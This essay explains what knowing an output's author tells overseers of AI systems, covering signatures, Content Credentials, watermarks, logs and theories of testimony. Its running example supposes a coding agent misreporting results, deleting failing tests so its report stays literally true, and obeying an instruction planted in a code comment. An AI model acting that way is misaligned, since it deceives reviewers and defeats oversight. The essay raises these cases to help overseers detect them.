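# What knowing an output's author does and does not license an overseer to believe

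## What authenticity, integrity and trustworthiness each mean

People who supervise AI systems often know which system produced an output. They may know this from a login, a label on a file or a digital signature. This information is part of the output's provenance, which is the recorded history of who or what made it, from what materials, and what has happened to it since. An overseer is any person or AI system that has to decide whether to believe, approve or act on an output. Provenance lets an overseer use what people have learned about a source when judging its output, but it can also make the overseer confident in a claim that nobody has checked. Which of these happens depends largely on whether the overseer separates several questions that people often confuse when they call a source "authentic" or "trusted". Historians, archivists and lawyers learned to separate these questions long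 before AI systems existed.

### A signed test report

Suppose a company assigns an AI coding agent to change part of its payment software. When it finishes, the agent sends its reviewer a report that all 412 tests passed and the change is safe to release. The company's software attaches a digital signature to the report, a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute for that exact text. The reviewer's software confirms that the signature is valid, and the reviewer must now decide whether to approve the release.

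Such an agent is built around a language model, a program trained on very large quantities of text to compute how probable each possible next piece of a text is. Software picks a piece, appends it and runs the computation again, building up sentences or code. A model version is one fixed set of the numbers that training produces. Developers often sell successive versions under a single product name, so two reports bearing the same name may come from different versions. The company that deploys a model usually writes a system prompt, a text placed before everything else the model processes, which sets out the job and the rules. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software executes it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

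If the tests ran at all, a test runner, which is an ordinary program and not a language model, executed them and printed a count. The model then wrote the report, a sentence about that count. The signature covers the sentence, but nothing ensures that the sentence matches the count.

### Four questions about the report

The reviewer can ask:

1. Did this agent write the report? An output has authenticity when it really comes from the source named on it.
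2. Is the report unaltered? An output has integrity when nobody has changed it since a stated moment, here the moment of signing.
3. Is the agent reliable on such matters? A source has trustworthiness when it is competent and honest enough, on the matter at hand, for others to believe its word.
4. Is the statement true? Did all 412 tests pass, and is the change safe to release?

A valid signature bears on authenticity and integrity, but not on whether the agent is good at testing software. A few variations on the example show that authenticity, integrity and trustworthiness can vary independently.

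If nine tests kept failing and the agent reported a clean run anyway, the report is authentic and intact, but false. A report can also be false by mistake. An agent with an excellent record and no tendency to misreport might run the tests on yesterday's copy of the code, where all 412 did pass, and sign a report that is wrong about the current code. A forged report can be true. A contractor in a hurry might run the tests by hand, see 412 passes and type up a report under the agent's name. A reviewer who detects the forgery should drop any confidence based on the agent's record, and may have doubts about the contractor, but has not learned that any test failed. Tampering can even make a report more accurate. If the agent wrote 421 by mistake and a colleague corrected the figure after the report was signed, the report has lost its integrity even though the new figure is correct.

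Authorship still matters, because the reviewer can apply the agent's record of past accuracy to this report only if the agent wrote it and nobody has altered it since. Authenticity and integrity let the reviewer use evidence about the source to judge the statement, but they don't supply that evidence. The reviewer can also rerun the 412 tests instead of relying on the source. That would settle the claim about the tests but not the claim about safety, because a change can pass every test and still do damage that the tests don't cover.

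The reviewer ultimately wants a justified belief. A belief is justified when the person who holds it has good enough grounds for it, whether or not it is true. A reviewer who approves changes by tossing a coin will sometimes be right without justification, and one who relies on a long, well-checked record may be justified but wrong in a particular case. Justification comes in degrees, and a change to a payment system calls for more of it than a spelling correction does. Philosophers disagree about how much justification a bare statement supplies before the hearer knows anything about the speaker.

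A valid signature can raise a reviewer's confidence in a report only as far as the reliability of the agent that signed it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the agent is right 90% of the time when it reports a clean test run, forged reports of a clean run are right 50% of the time, and the reviewer thinks there is a 2% chance that this report is forged. Before checking the signature, the reviewer should be 89.2% confident that the tests passed (0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.5). If the signature then rules out forgery completely, confidence should rise to 90%. If the chance of forgery were 40% instead, the same check would raise confidence from 74% to 90%. A reviewer who sees the valid signature and feels 99% sure has false assurance, meaning confidence that rose because a check succeeded, even though the check did not test what the reviewer now believes.

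### The historian's two kinds of criticism

Historians work largely from documents whose authors they cannot question. *Introduction to the Study of History* (Langlois and Seignobos, 1898), a French manual of method, divides the handling of such documents into two stages. In external criticism, the historian establishes whether the text has changed since its author finished it, and who that author was. In internal criticism, the historian then considers what the author meant, whether he believed what he wrote, and whether he was justified in believing it.

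They bluntly criticised the word "authentic", which they thought historians had borrowed from the courts to bad effect. In their account, the word describes only where a document came from, not whether its contents are correct. Yet certainty about a document's origin inspires a respect that disposes readers to accept its contents without discussion. This is the same false assurance the reviewer has, described more than a century earlier. One of their examples is Charles IX of France, who falsely boasted of having organised the St Bartholomew's Day massacre. Proving that he made the boast would not make it true. They also knew of the reverse case, in which forgers attached false names to works of real merit.

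Langlois and Seignobos wrote that a historian may infer from a signature that the signer agreed to the report, but not that he was present at the events in it. The reviewer cannot infer even that anyone agreed to the text, because the company's software signs whatever the agent produces.

Their remedy was to examine each part of a document separately, since one may be false while the rest are accurate. A deed of sale, for example, contains a date, a place, a seller, a buyer, an object and a price. If an author copied a passage from an older work, it is the older author who vouches for it. Both rules apply to the test report. The figure of 412 is, at best, copied from the test runner, so its credibility depends on the runner and on how accurately the model copied it. "Safe to release" is the model's own addition, so confidence in the test runner is no reason to believe it.

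Langlois and Seignobos divided trustworthiness into good faith and accuracy, but noted that historians seldom need the division, because a false statement is equally false whether its author lied or made a mistake. The division is more useful to an overseer of AI systems, because the agent, unlike the historian's author, will write more reports, and the overseer must guess where their errors will fall. Careless errors can occur anywhere, so spot checks of easy items will catch a fair share of them, but misreporting that wins approval may be concentrated where overseers rarely look, and the same checks could miss all of it.

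The two historians' manual is too strict for the reviewer's purposes when it calls a document of wholly unknown author, place and date "good for nothing". That may be right for someone who can study past events only through the traces they left, but a reviewer can learn a good deal about an anonymous program by running it.

### Authentic and reliable records

Archivists define these terms slightly differently. Luciana Duranti (1995), in *Reliability and Authenticity*, calls a record authentic when it is the document it claims to be and has not been manipulated or substituted since its completion. This covers both authenticity and integrity as defined above. She calls a record reliable when people can treat it as the fact it stands for, as an official treats a certificate of citizenship as citizenship. Proving that a record is authentic does not make it more reliable than it was when it was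 made. In her example, which resembles the signed test report, sealing or time-stamping an electronic message that was not produced under a controlled procedure makes the message authentic but not reliable, so its worth remains uncertain.

On her account, reliability has only two sources. One is completeness of form, which includes a date and a signature that makes a person responsible for the content. The other is control over the procedure for creating the record. She compares two memos from a manager to an employee. The manager signs one by hand and the records office routes it, while the other goes straight to the employee's e-mail with no control. Both are originals, but the employee may act on the first and should verify the second. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, reproduces a later definition by Duranti, Suderman and Todd (2008). Under that definition, whoever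 makes the record is solely responsible for its reliability, so careful storage afterwards cannot make it reliable.

Duranti holds that more rigorous and detailed rules yield more reliable records, which might suggest giving the agent a stricter form to fill in. But Langlois and Seignobos argued that the rigid rules behind official documents encourage falsification, of the surrounding details if not the main facts, because a clerk whose meeting did not follow the rules must still write that it did. A release form with a compulsory line reading "all tests passed" creates the same incentive to falsify.

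The two views conflict less than they seem to, because some of Duranti's rules govern who does the recording. One such rule might require different people to record the same facts. She also cites Roman municipalities, where officials copied private agreements into public registers. The copies were more reliable than the originals because a public procedure had produced them. The equivalent for the reviewer would be a separate server that runs the tests and records the count where the agent cannot write. A longer form completed by the agent would not improve the record in this way.

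For Duranti, a record that is both reliable in this sense and authentic is presumed to have true content, though later evidence can overturn that presumption. Duranti (2007), summarising later research on digital records, listed accuracy as a separate component of trustworthiness, alongside reliability and authenticity.

### Authentication in United States courts

American evidence law treats the same distinctions as separate requirements. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Open Casebook's *Article IX* reprints, a party offering an item must produce enough evidence to support a finding "that the item is what the proponent claims it is". This is a low standard. In the official note to the rule, which the study site Crushendo reproduces, the drafters warned that authentication "by no means assures admission", since other bars such as hearsay may remain. Hearsay is a statement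 made out of court that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts generally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. A court may therefore exclude a letter even when there is no doubt who wrote it.

Authenticating an output does not establish that it is reliable. Rule 902(13) allows a qualified person to authenticate a computer's output by written certificate. Logikcull's *New Amendments Bring Federal Rules of Evidence Into the 21st Century* quotes the committee's explanation that certifying a spreadsheet "establishes only that the output came from the computer", and the other side may still object that the figures are unreliable.

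These rules fit AI output badly. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the hearsay rule probably does not apply to it, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. It is also unclear whether the reliability standards for expert witnesses apply when no expert testifies, as when the only witness is a technician who pressed the button. An authenticated output could therefore reach a jury without anyone having examined its reliability. The judges' committee that Furman chairs drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. A party offering AI output without an expert would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The court would consider whether anyone had validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances.

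Rule 707 is still a draft. The committee declined to advance it in May 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says it could not take effect for more than three years. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the committee scheduled an October symposium on whether courts need the rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

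The committee is also holding in reserve a stricter authentication test for suspected deepfakes (recordings or images fabricated with AI). A party with real evidence of fabrication could require the other side to prove that the item is more likely than not authentic. The need looks small so far. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 931 judges had faced such a challenge. The stricter test would still concern only origin, so an authentic recording of a man telling a lie would pass it.

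The law does not fully separate authenticity from reliability. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate the product of a process by showing that the process "produces an accurate result", which sounds much more like a test of reliability than of origin. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* (2026), an essay on how federal courts have used the provision, reports the complaint that its wording conflates the two. Furman's committee treats reliability as the stricter requirement. Output that meets the reliability standard of the draft Rule 707 would automatically satisfy Rule 901(b)(9), but output that satisfies only Rule 901(b)(9) would not be admitted.

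## Establishing which system produced an output and whether it was altered

Suppose a company runs forty coding agents, built on two models from an outside developer, and gives each agent its own system prompt. The company's software signs their test reports in the company's name. A reviewer who has confirmed the signature on a report knows which company it came from, but not which agent wrote it or which model version that agent was using.

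### What "author" can mean

For an AI output, the word could refer to:

1. the company, meaning either the developer that trained the model or the business that deployed it;
2. the model, in the loose sense of a product name;
3. the exact model version;
4. the whole configuration, which is the version together with its system prompt, its tools and the person whose request set it to work.

Which of these to treat as the author depends on the purpose. Someone seeking compensation for a failed payment will mostly care about the company. An overseer who wants to predict errors needs something closer to the configuration, because the same version may write accurate reports with a working test runner and useless ones with a broken one. Most available checks identify only the company or the model, so an overseer can easily verify one author and then trust another. For example, they may confirm that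 a report came from a particular company and trust it because one of that company's agents has an excellent record, when a different agent wrote it.

The configuration should include the person who made the request because some of the content may be theirs. If a developer pastes in notes and asks the agent to turn them into a report, the agent chooses the words for claims the developer supplied. Under the rule that Langlois and Seignobos applied to copied passages, the developer, not the agent, vouches for those claims.

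### Digital signatures

To sign a file, software first computes a hash, a short number derived from the file's contents by a standard procedure. Changing even one character changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash under the procedures in current use. The software then combines the hash with a secret key to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits both the key and the file. An organisation called a certificate authority issues a certificate that links the public key to a name.

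A valid signature shows that someone or something with access to the secret key signed exactly this file. If all forty agents send their reports through one signing service, the signature doesn't show which agent sent the report. The company could give each agent its own key, or have the signing service add the model version and a hash of the system prompt to each report before signing it. These added details would give the reviewer evidence about the configuration, but that evidence would be only as reliable as the signing service's records.

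A signature also stays valid when the report goes out of date. If someone attaches last week's report of a clean run to today's code, the reviewer's software will still accept the signature. The signed text therefore has to identify the code the agent tested, so that the reviewer can compare it with the code awaiting release.

### Content Credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for recording the history of images, video, audio and documents. Each record, called a Content Credential, has three parts (C2PA, 2025). Assertions are statements about the file, such as which tool created or edited it. The claim connects those assertions to the signer, and the claim signature is a digital signature that seals the whole record.

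Every credential must contain an assertion about what the signer did to the file and a second assertion, called a hard binding, which is typically a hash of the file's content. Because the hard binding is inside the sealed record, altering the file or moving the credential to a different file causes a mismatch.

Software that checks a credential carries out roughly these steps:

1. It recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the hard binding.
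2. It checks the assertions against the claim, and the claim against the claim signature.
3. It checks that the signer's certificate comes from an authority on the C2PA trust list, a list of certificate authorities that C2PA has approved.
4. It reads the time-stamp, if there is one. An independent service issues this to show that the file and credential existed at a given moment. Without it, the credential becomes invalid when the signer's certificate expires.

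C2PA calls a credential that passes the third step "trusted", which means much less than "trustworthy". To join the list, an authority must follow C2PA's rules for issuing certificates, and a related programme assesses whether products that create credentials are secure. Neither process assesses whether signers are honest or competent in what they assert. C2PA's September 2025 document says that credentials "do not provide value judgments" about whether provenance data is true, and that they show only whether the data is well formed, untampered with and from a signer associated with a known list.

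C2PA adds, in a general explainer, that provenance alone cannot show whether content is true. An overseer therefore has to consider that a tool might record that it edited a photograph when it actually generated it, or might correctly record the history of a document whose contents are wrong.

C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust in a claim on the identity of the signer whose key signed it. According to C2PA's security guidance, the specification has focused since version 2.0 on the software or device that makes the claim, and its term "actor" no longer covers people or organisations. An optional extension, CAWG's *Identity Assertion*, lets a named person or organisation add their own signature. This signature is generally meant to show that the named party authorised the work or actively took part in it, so a manager who approved a report and an analyst who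 wrote it could both sign.

A credential can also list ingredients, the earlier material that went into the file, which can include the prompt given to a generative AI system. It can therefore describe more of the configuration than a bare signature does. But the finished file usually doesn't contain the ingredients themselves, so a later reader cannot check their hard bindings. The tool checks the binding when it adds an ingredient and records the result, and the reader has to rely on that record.

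Credentials can have gaps. If someone crops a photograph in software that ignores credentials, nothing records the crop. When a compatible tool later signs the cropped picture, C2PA treats the new signer as implicitly vouching for the crop, and argues that people can still trust the picture if they trust that signer. This argument seems reasonable when the signer is a newspaper's picture desk that has looked at the photograph, but it is much weaker when the signer is a program that signs whatever it receives.

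Social media platforms often strip or break credentials when they resize an image. C2PA's remedy is a soft binding, either an invisible watermark or a fingerprint computed from the content's features, which software can use to find a stored copy of the credential. Soft bindings work because they tolerate changes to the file, so a credential recovered this way is evidence of where the content came from but does not show that it has remained unaltered.

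### Text watermarks

Text formats cannot hold an embedded credential, and a credential in a separate file is left behind when someone copies a paragraph into an email. A text watermark avoids this problem because it is encoded in the choice of words.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes how the company watermarks text from its Claude models, using a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. When several next words would do equally well, a random number normally settles the choice. With watermarking, that number comes from a secret key and the few preceding words. In SynthID-Text, the key assigns numbers to the candidate words, which then compete in several rounds, and words with higher numbers tend to win. Someone with the key can later recompute the numbers for a finished text and check whether they are higher than chance would produce.

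A watermark is easier to detect in a longer passage, as a simplified example with invented figures shows. Suppose the key gives every word a 0 or a 1, and ordinary text averages 0.5 while watermarked text averages 0.6. In a passage with 20 free choices of word, ordinary text scores about 10 and watermarked text about 12. The standard deviation for ordinary text is about 2.2, so the detector cannot tell the two apart. With 500 free choices, the expected scores are 250 and 300 and the standard deviation is only about 11, so a score of 300 would be more than four standard deviations above the average for ordinary text.

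A watermark can only affect wording that the model is free to vary. Anthropic gives the example of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica", so the watermark can't affect it. Code generally carries less of a watermark than prose for the same reason. In the test report, the figure 412 is not a free choice, and a one-sentence report would contain few free choices, so a watermark would probably be undetectable in the sentence the reviewer most needs to trace.

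A watermark is also poor evidence that an output is unaltered. Changing one character invalidates a signature, but a watermark may survive light editing. Someone could change "failed" to "passed" in a long report and leave the watermark easily detectable.

### Claude's marks under the European code

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is a voluntary guide to meeting that requirement, and it had around 190 signatories, including Anthropic, by the end of July 2026. According to Tech Policy Press, no single technique satisfies the Act's four requirements of effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability, so the code calls for a combination of several. The final version requires signed and time-stamped metadata and, according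 to the law firm Freshfields, watermarks on free-form text longer than 200 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

Claude models launched in the EU on or after 2 August 2026 watermark their text and attach Content Credentials to supported files, wherever people use them. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* shows that the company has since extended marking to many earlier models. For six of these, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the text watermark may be unreliable if the user changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Anyone can check a file's credential with a free tool. The text detector is in private preview, open to regulators, journalists, researchers and some others, so many overseers cannot yet use it.

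Watermark detection estimates only how likely it is that Claude wrote some of the text. It doesn't identify the user, the organisation or the conversation, and it cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so a speech that a minister wrote in Portuguese may carry a full watermark in English.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude only to clean up, translate or format their own drafts could mark them with an AI signature. This is right for translation but probably overstated for light proofreading, because nearly all the words remain the human writer's and, as Anthropic points out, a few corrections may be too little to detect. Much ordinary editing falls between these two cases, and the result will depend on how much Claude changed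 and how long the text is. The watermark also doesn't protect against deliberate misattribution, because anyone who wants a text to carry a genuine Claude watermark can ask Claude to reword it.

### What a detected or missing mark shows

Anthropic gives no error rates for its detector in either document, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a detector catches 95% of watermarked texts and wrongly flags 1% of others. It's tempting to conclude that a flagged text is 99% likely to carry a watermark. In fact the answer depends on how common watermarked texts are among those the overseer checks. If *p* is their share, the chance that a flagged text is really watermarked is

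0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)).

The table works this out for 10,000 texts.

| | 20% are watermarked | 1% are watermarked |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked texts flagged | 1,900 | 95 |
| Other texts flagged | 80 | 99 |
| Chance that a flagged text is watermarked | 96% | 49% |
| Watermarked texts missed | 100 | 5 |
| Other texts not flagged | 7,920 | 9,801 |
| Chance that an unflagged text is watermarked | 1.2% | 0.05% |

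The same detector gives strong evidence in one setting and roughly even odds in another. If few pupils use the model, a school that runs every essay through the detector would wrongly flag about as many pupils as it caught.

The United Nations University (UNU) has argued that false positives on human writing are less likely than people expect, because watermarked texts make up a small part of everything a model could plausibly write. If that is right, a flag is much stronger evidence of a watermark. With a false-positive rate of 0.01% instead of 1%, a flagged text would be 99% likely to be watermarked even if only 1% of texts were. The flag would still not establish that Claude was the original author.

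A missing mark is easier to misread than a detected one. In both columns of the table, an unflagged text almost certainly has no watermark, but it may still come from an AI system. The text may be too short or too heavily paraphrased. It may also come from a model without marking support, or from another company's model, whose watermark Anthropic's key cannot detect. Suppose that of the 10,000 texts in the 20% column, 5,000 come from people, 2,000 from AI systems with a watermark and 3,000 from AI systems without one. Before the check, the chance that a text came from an AI system was 50%. Among the 8,020 unflagged texts it is 38%, so a missing mark is only weak evidence of human authorship.

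C2PA's explainer similarly says that nobody should judge a file's trustworthiness purely by whether it has a credential. That is sensible advice for the open internet, where most files have never had one, but it would be bad advice for the reviewer at the payments company. If the company's software signs every report and nothing on the way to the reviewer removes signatures, an unsigned report is a reason to stop and investigate.

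### Providers' logs

A company that runs a model can log the time, account, model version, instructions and output of each request. To trace a text, an overseer asks the company to search the log for it. If the log is complete, this can establish the whole configuration that produced the text, which no watermark can do. Comparing the overseer's copy with the logged one also shows whether anyone has changed it.

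Mondaq reported that an earlier draft of the European code suggested logging for cases such as text, where other marks may be unreliable. Logging is optional in the final version. The law firm PLMJ notes that the code describes logging as better suited to text than to images or sound, but insufficient on its own.

The overseer has to trust whoever keeps the log. A provider may delete entries after a few weeks, decline to search them for privacy reasons, or have a stake in what the search finds. A company that deploys its own agents can keep a more reliable log by having separate software write it somewhere the agents cannot reach, much as the Roman officials in Duranti's example kept their own register of private agreements. It can also put a hash of each entry into the next one, so that anyone who later changes an old entry has to recompute every entry after it. If the company deposits the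 latest hash with an outsider, the outsider can notice when the log no longer matches. An agent's own summary of what it did needs checking like any other output, because the agent writes it.

### Whether an interface serves the model it names

Businesses usually reach a model through an interface on servers that someone else operates. Their software requests a model by name, and the answer comes back under that name. But the operator might be running a compressed copy to save money, a newer version, or a different model altogether. The operator's signature would be valid in every case, so it doesn't show which model produced the answer. Asking the model what it is doesn't settle the matter either, because its training text or system prompt may determine what it says.

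If the tester has a reference copy of the model, as is possible when the developer has published its weights, a statistical test can help show whether the interface serves the same model. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the reference copy and to the interface. If the model is the same, an answer from the interface should resemble the reference answers about as closely as the reference answers resemble one another. To judge whether a gap between the two sets of answers could be chance, the tester pools the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and measures the gap again, thousands of times. If the real gap is larger than almost all of the random ones, the interface is probably serving something different.

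Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a test of this sort in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They applied it to 31 commercial interfaces offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 served something statistically different from the versions Meta had released. The test doesn't identify the cause, which could be compression or different settings, so the result doesn't show that the 11 operators were dishonest or that their answers were worse. But anyone using those 11 interfaces who relied on published results for Llama was relying on results for a somewhat different system.

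Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. With about ten answers per prompt, the test detected a range of altered models with a median probability of 77%, so a fair number would have passed. An operator could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. If a developer keeps a model's weights secret, an outsider has no independent reference copy, and can at best compare the interface's answers with its earlier ones or with those from the developer's own interface. The test also covers an interface over a period of time, so it can support the assumption that a certain version was running in the week the agent wrote its report, but it cannot authenticate the report itself.

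### What can go wrong before signing

Signatures and credentials protect a file only from the moment of signing, so a file that was already wrong stays wrong and still carries a valid signature. The agent that wrote the test report might have stated something false. It might have followed an instruction planted in a code comment for any AI system to describe the change as safe. It might have left out that it deleted nine failing tests before running the remaining 412, in which case its report that all 412 passed would still be literally true. Or an intruder might have taken control of the agent or its tools before the report reached the signing service.

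The best-known case of compromise before signing is the attack on SolarWinds, which involved no AI. SolarWinds is an American company that sells Orion, software that organisations use to manage their computer networks. Intruders broke into its network in September 2019. In February 2020 they inserted a backdoor into an Orion update while the company's build system was turning the source code into a finished program. SolarWinds then signed the update and distributed it as usual. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, including several US government departments, but the intruders exploited only a small fraction of those customers.

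A customer who checked the signature would have learned, correctly, that the update came from SolarWinds and that nobody had changed it since the company signed it. SolarWinds was the author in the sense that it signed and released the update, but the intruders had written the malicious code in it. Customers were relying on the company's record of producing sound software, which did not cover code from intruders.

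Cameras have also failed in another way, by signing something they should not have. In August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera attach Content Credentials to photographs. Nikon confirmed a fault within about a week and suspended the service. Adam Horshack, the photographer who discovered the fault, later got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Nikon then invalidated every certificate it had issued and told customers that the credentials on their pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance.

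Photographers who had done nothing wrong lost their credentials along with everyone else. C2PA's design lets an authority revoke just the signatures from a certain period, which helps if a thief steals a key on a known date. The fault in Nikon's service had been there since the service began, so no date separated genuine pictures from possible forgeries.

Revocation also failed to stop the forgeries from passing as valid, because the available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default. Horshack's pictures failed only when he forced the tools to check for revocation. An overseer who relies on such a tool should find out whether it does so.

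Nikon's failure was not the only one. In August 2026, Buchanan reported in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* that he had obtained valid camera credentials for an AI-generated image.

One response is to sign earlier. In September 2026 Apple announced Reference Image, an iPhone feature that signs the data from the camera's sensor at the moment of capture, which leaves less opportunity for tampering before the file is finished. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, welcomed it after more than a decade of arguing for such features, and quoted Apple's promise that people could verify "exactly what the camera sensor saw". But InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reported that developers soon asked what the signature proves if someone photographs a screen. C2PA's security guidance describes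 the same problem with a picture of a television. The camera signs an accurate record of what came through the lens, but the viewer mistakes it for a picture of a real event.

The payments company could also have the test runner sign its own count before the agent sees it. The reviewer could then tell if the agent misreported the figure. But if someone had set the test runner to run on yesterday's code, it would still produce a validly signed count of 412.

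## Deciding how far to trust a source before there is evidence about it

The payments company deploys a new coding agent, and its first report lists all 412 tests as passed. The report has a valid signature and a complete log entry, so the reviewer knows exactly which configuration wrote it, down to the system prompt. But nobody has yet checked anything this configuration has produced. How far should the reviewer trust the reported test results?

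Philosophers have asked much the same question about human strangers since the eighteenth century. They call a statement testimony when a speaker offers it as true and others may believe it because the speaker said it. Some, including Álvarez and Espinosa (2024) in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, deny that AI systems can testify, but the reviewer still has to decide what to do with the report. Reductionists hold that a hearer is justified in believing testimony only if they have reasons to think the source reliable that don't themselves rest on someone's word. Anti-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe testimony unless there is a reason to doubt it.

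### Hume's argument from experience

The classic statement of reductionism is in David Hume's *Of Miracles* (1748). Hume accepted that no reasoning is more common or more useful than reasoning from what witnesses report, but he could find nothing in a report that ties it to the event it describes. In his view, people learn that reports tend to match facts in the same way they learn that fire burns wood, from repeated experience. Experience has taught them that memory is fairly retentive, that people commonly incline towards the truth, and that they feel shame when caught lying. Without those discoveries, he wrote, "we should never repose the least confidence in human testimony".

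Confidence in a report should depend on how regularly reports of that kind have turned out true. Hume gives the example of gossip about marriages in country towns. When two young people of equal rank have met twice, the whole neighbourhood pairs them off, because people enjoy being first with such news. A sensible person therefore waits for better evidence, though the same neighbours might be reliable about the price of corn. Hume also thought we should be suspicious when witnesses contradict one another, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak with too much hesitation or vehemence.

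On Hume's account, experience of people is a poor guide to the new agent. Shame and an inclination to truth are human traits, and years of dealing with colleagues give the reviewer no evidence that a language model has either, or anything with the same effect. A reviewer who follows Hume would have to collect new observations of such systems, though not necessarily of this exact agent.

### Testimony in general, or this speaker now

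Later reductionists disagree about which regularity the hearer must have observed. Global reductionists think the hearer needs only reasons to believe that testimony in general is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of a friend who says he got a puppy. The hearer concludes that he did, because he said so and most people tend to say true things.

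The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected in *Testimony* (1992) that nobody has the evidence this requires. Hume had based trust in testimony on "our observation" of how truthful people are. If that means each person's own observations, there are far too few, since hardly anyone has personally compared reports about medicine or ancient history with the facts. If it means humanity's pooled observations, each person knows about nearly all of them only through being told, so the argument is circular. Checking one informant against another doesn't help, because to confirm what Alice said I may have to rely on Bill, and to know that Bill is reliable I may have to rely on Carly.

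In *Against Gullibility* (1994), Elizabeth Fricker argued that testimony is too varied a category for its overall reliability to be useful. Your friends are probably very reliable about which music they like and less so about politics. The claim that AI output is usually accurate has the same problem, because it averages over translations, arithmetic and assurances about payment software.

A global reductionist's trust in a source relies on a premise about speakers in general, so the author's identity matters only if it shows whether the author belongs to the group the hearer has observed. Learning which colleague wrote a report would not change a reviewer's confidence in it, but learning that a language model wrote it would remove whatever support the reviewer had drawn from experience of people.

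Fricker defends local reductionism, on which the hearer needs reasons to think that this speaker is reliable on this matter and this occasion. She denies that hearers have a right to assume, without evidence, that an arbitrary speaker is trustworthy, and she requires them to monitor the speaker throughout for signs of insincerity or incompetence. Hearers don't have to investigate every speaker in advance, and much of the monitoring can happen without conscious thought. But if such signs were present, the hearer would have to notice them and withhold belief.

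People may not be able to do this. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian 2010) argues from psychological research on lie detection that monitoring speakers is about as reliable as trusting them blindly. If so, Fricker's requirement wastes attention. The reply is that this research tests whether people can spot lies from a speaker's behaviour, while in ordinary life they also use what they know about the speaker, such as whether she was in a position to know, what she would gain by lying, and whether anyone would find out. This reply seems sound as far as it goes, though it makes the speaker's identity more important and her demeanour less so. The reviewer would lose little by ignoring demeanour, because a model can produce the same assured sentence whether the test runner printed 412 passes or 403.

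A local reductionist therefore values the author's name because it leads to evidence about the author's reliability. In an invented example, 30 of the company's 40 agents are right 95% of the time when they report a clean run, and the other 10 are right 60% of the time. A reviewer who knows only that one of the 40 reported a clean run, each being equally likely, should be about 86% confident in the report. Learning which agent wrote it changes that to 95% or 60%. But if nobody had ever checked the agents' reports, learning the name would not change the reviewer's confidence, however securely the signature established who wrote the report.

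The newly deployed agent has no track record for the reviewer to look up by name. The reviewer may still have other reasons to trust or distrust it, such as how other agents running the same model version have performed.

### The child and the traveller

Critics object that local reductionism demands more evidence than many hearers have. A three-year-old has not lived long enough to confirm more than a few of her parents' statements, and seems to have no independent reason to think them reliable. Yet she surely learns a great deal from what they tell her. The Stanford Encyclopedia also gives the example of a traveller who has just arrived in a foreign country and asks someone in the street for directions. The traveller seems justified in believing the answer, that the hotel is three blocks away, while knowing almost nothing about the person or about how honestly people in the area answer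 such questions.

The traveller is the easier case for a reductionist. As the philosopher Tim Kenyon has argued, a hearer who knows little about a speaker can still draw on the context. A local person would probably know where the hotel is, and a passer-by has little to gain from sending a stranger the wrong way. The traveller therefore has reasons to trust the directions, even if he never puts them into words.

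Children are a harder case for reductionism. Fricker later proposed that adults need positive reasons to believe what they hear, but that children in a developmental phase may believe it as long as they have no reason to doubt it. This allows children to gain knowledge from what they are told, but it weakens reductionism somewhat. Adults assess speakers using language and general knowledge that they acquired as trusting children, so even a careful adult's reasons depend partly on trust without evidence. Others dispute the premise that young children lack positive reasons, citing studies that suggest they, and even infants, can appreciate reasons for trusting one person over another.

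None of this entitles the reviewer to believe the report without evidence. A child doesn't know how testimony goes wrong, but the reviewer could list a dozen ways a test report might be false. That difference also matters to anti-reductionists.

### Reid's two principles

Thomas Reid, a contemporary and critic of Hume, thought that people trust others before experience gives them grounds to. His *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) described two principles that God had planted in human nature so that people could learn from one another. The principle of veracity is a propensity to speak the truth. Reid argued that people need some temptation to lie but none to tell the truth, and he wrote of even the greatest liars that "where they lie once, they speak truth a hundred times". The principle of credulity is a disposition to believe what others say. It is unlimited in children until they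 encounter deceit, and it remains strong throughout life.

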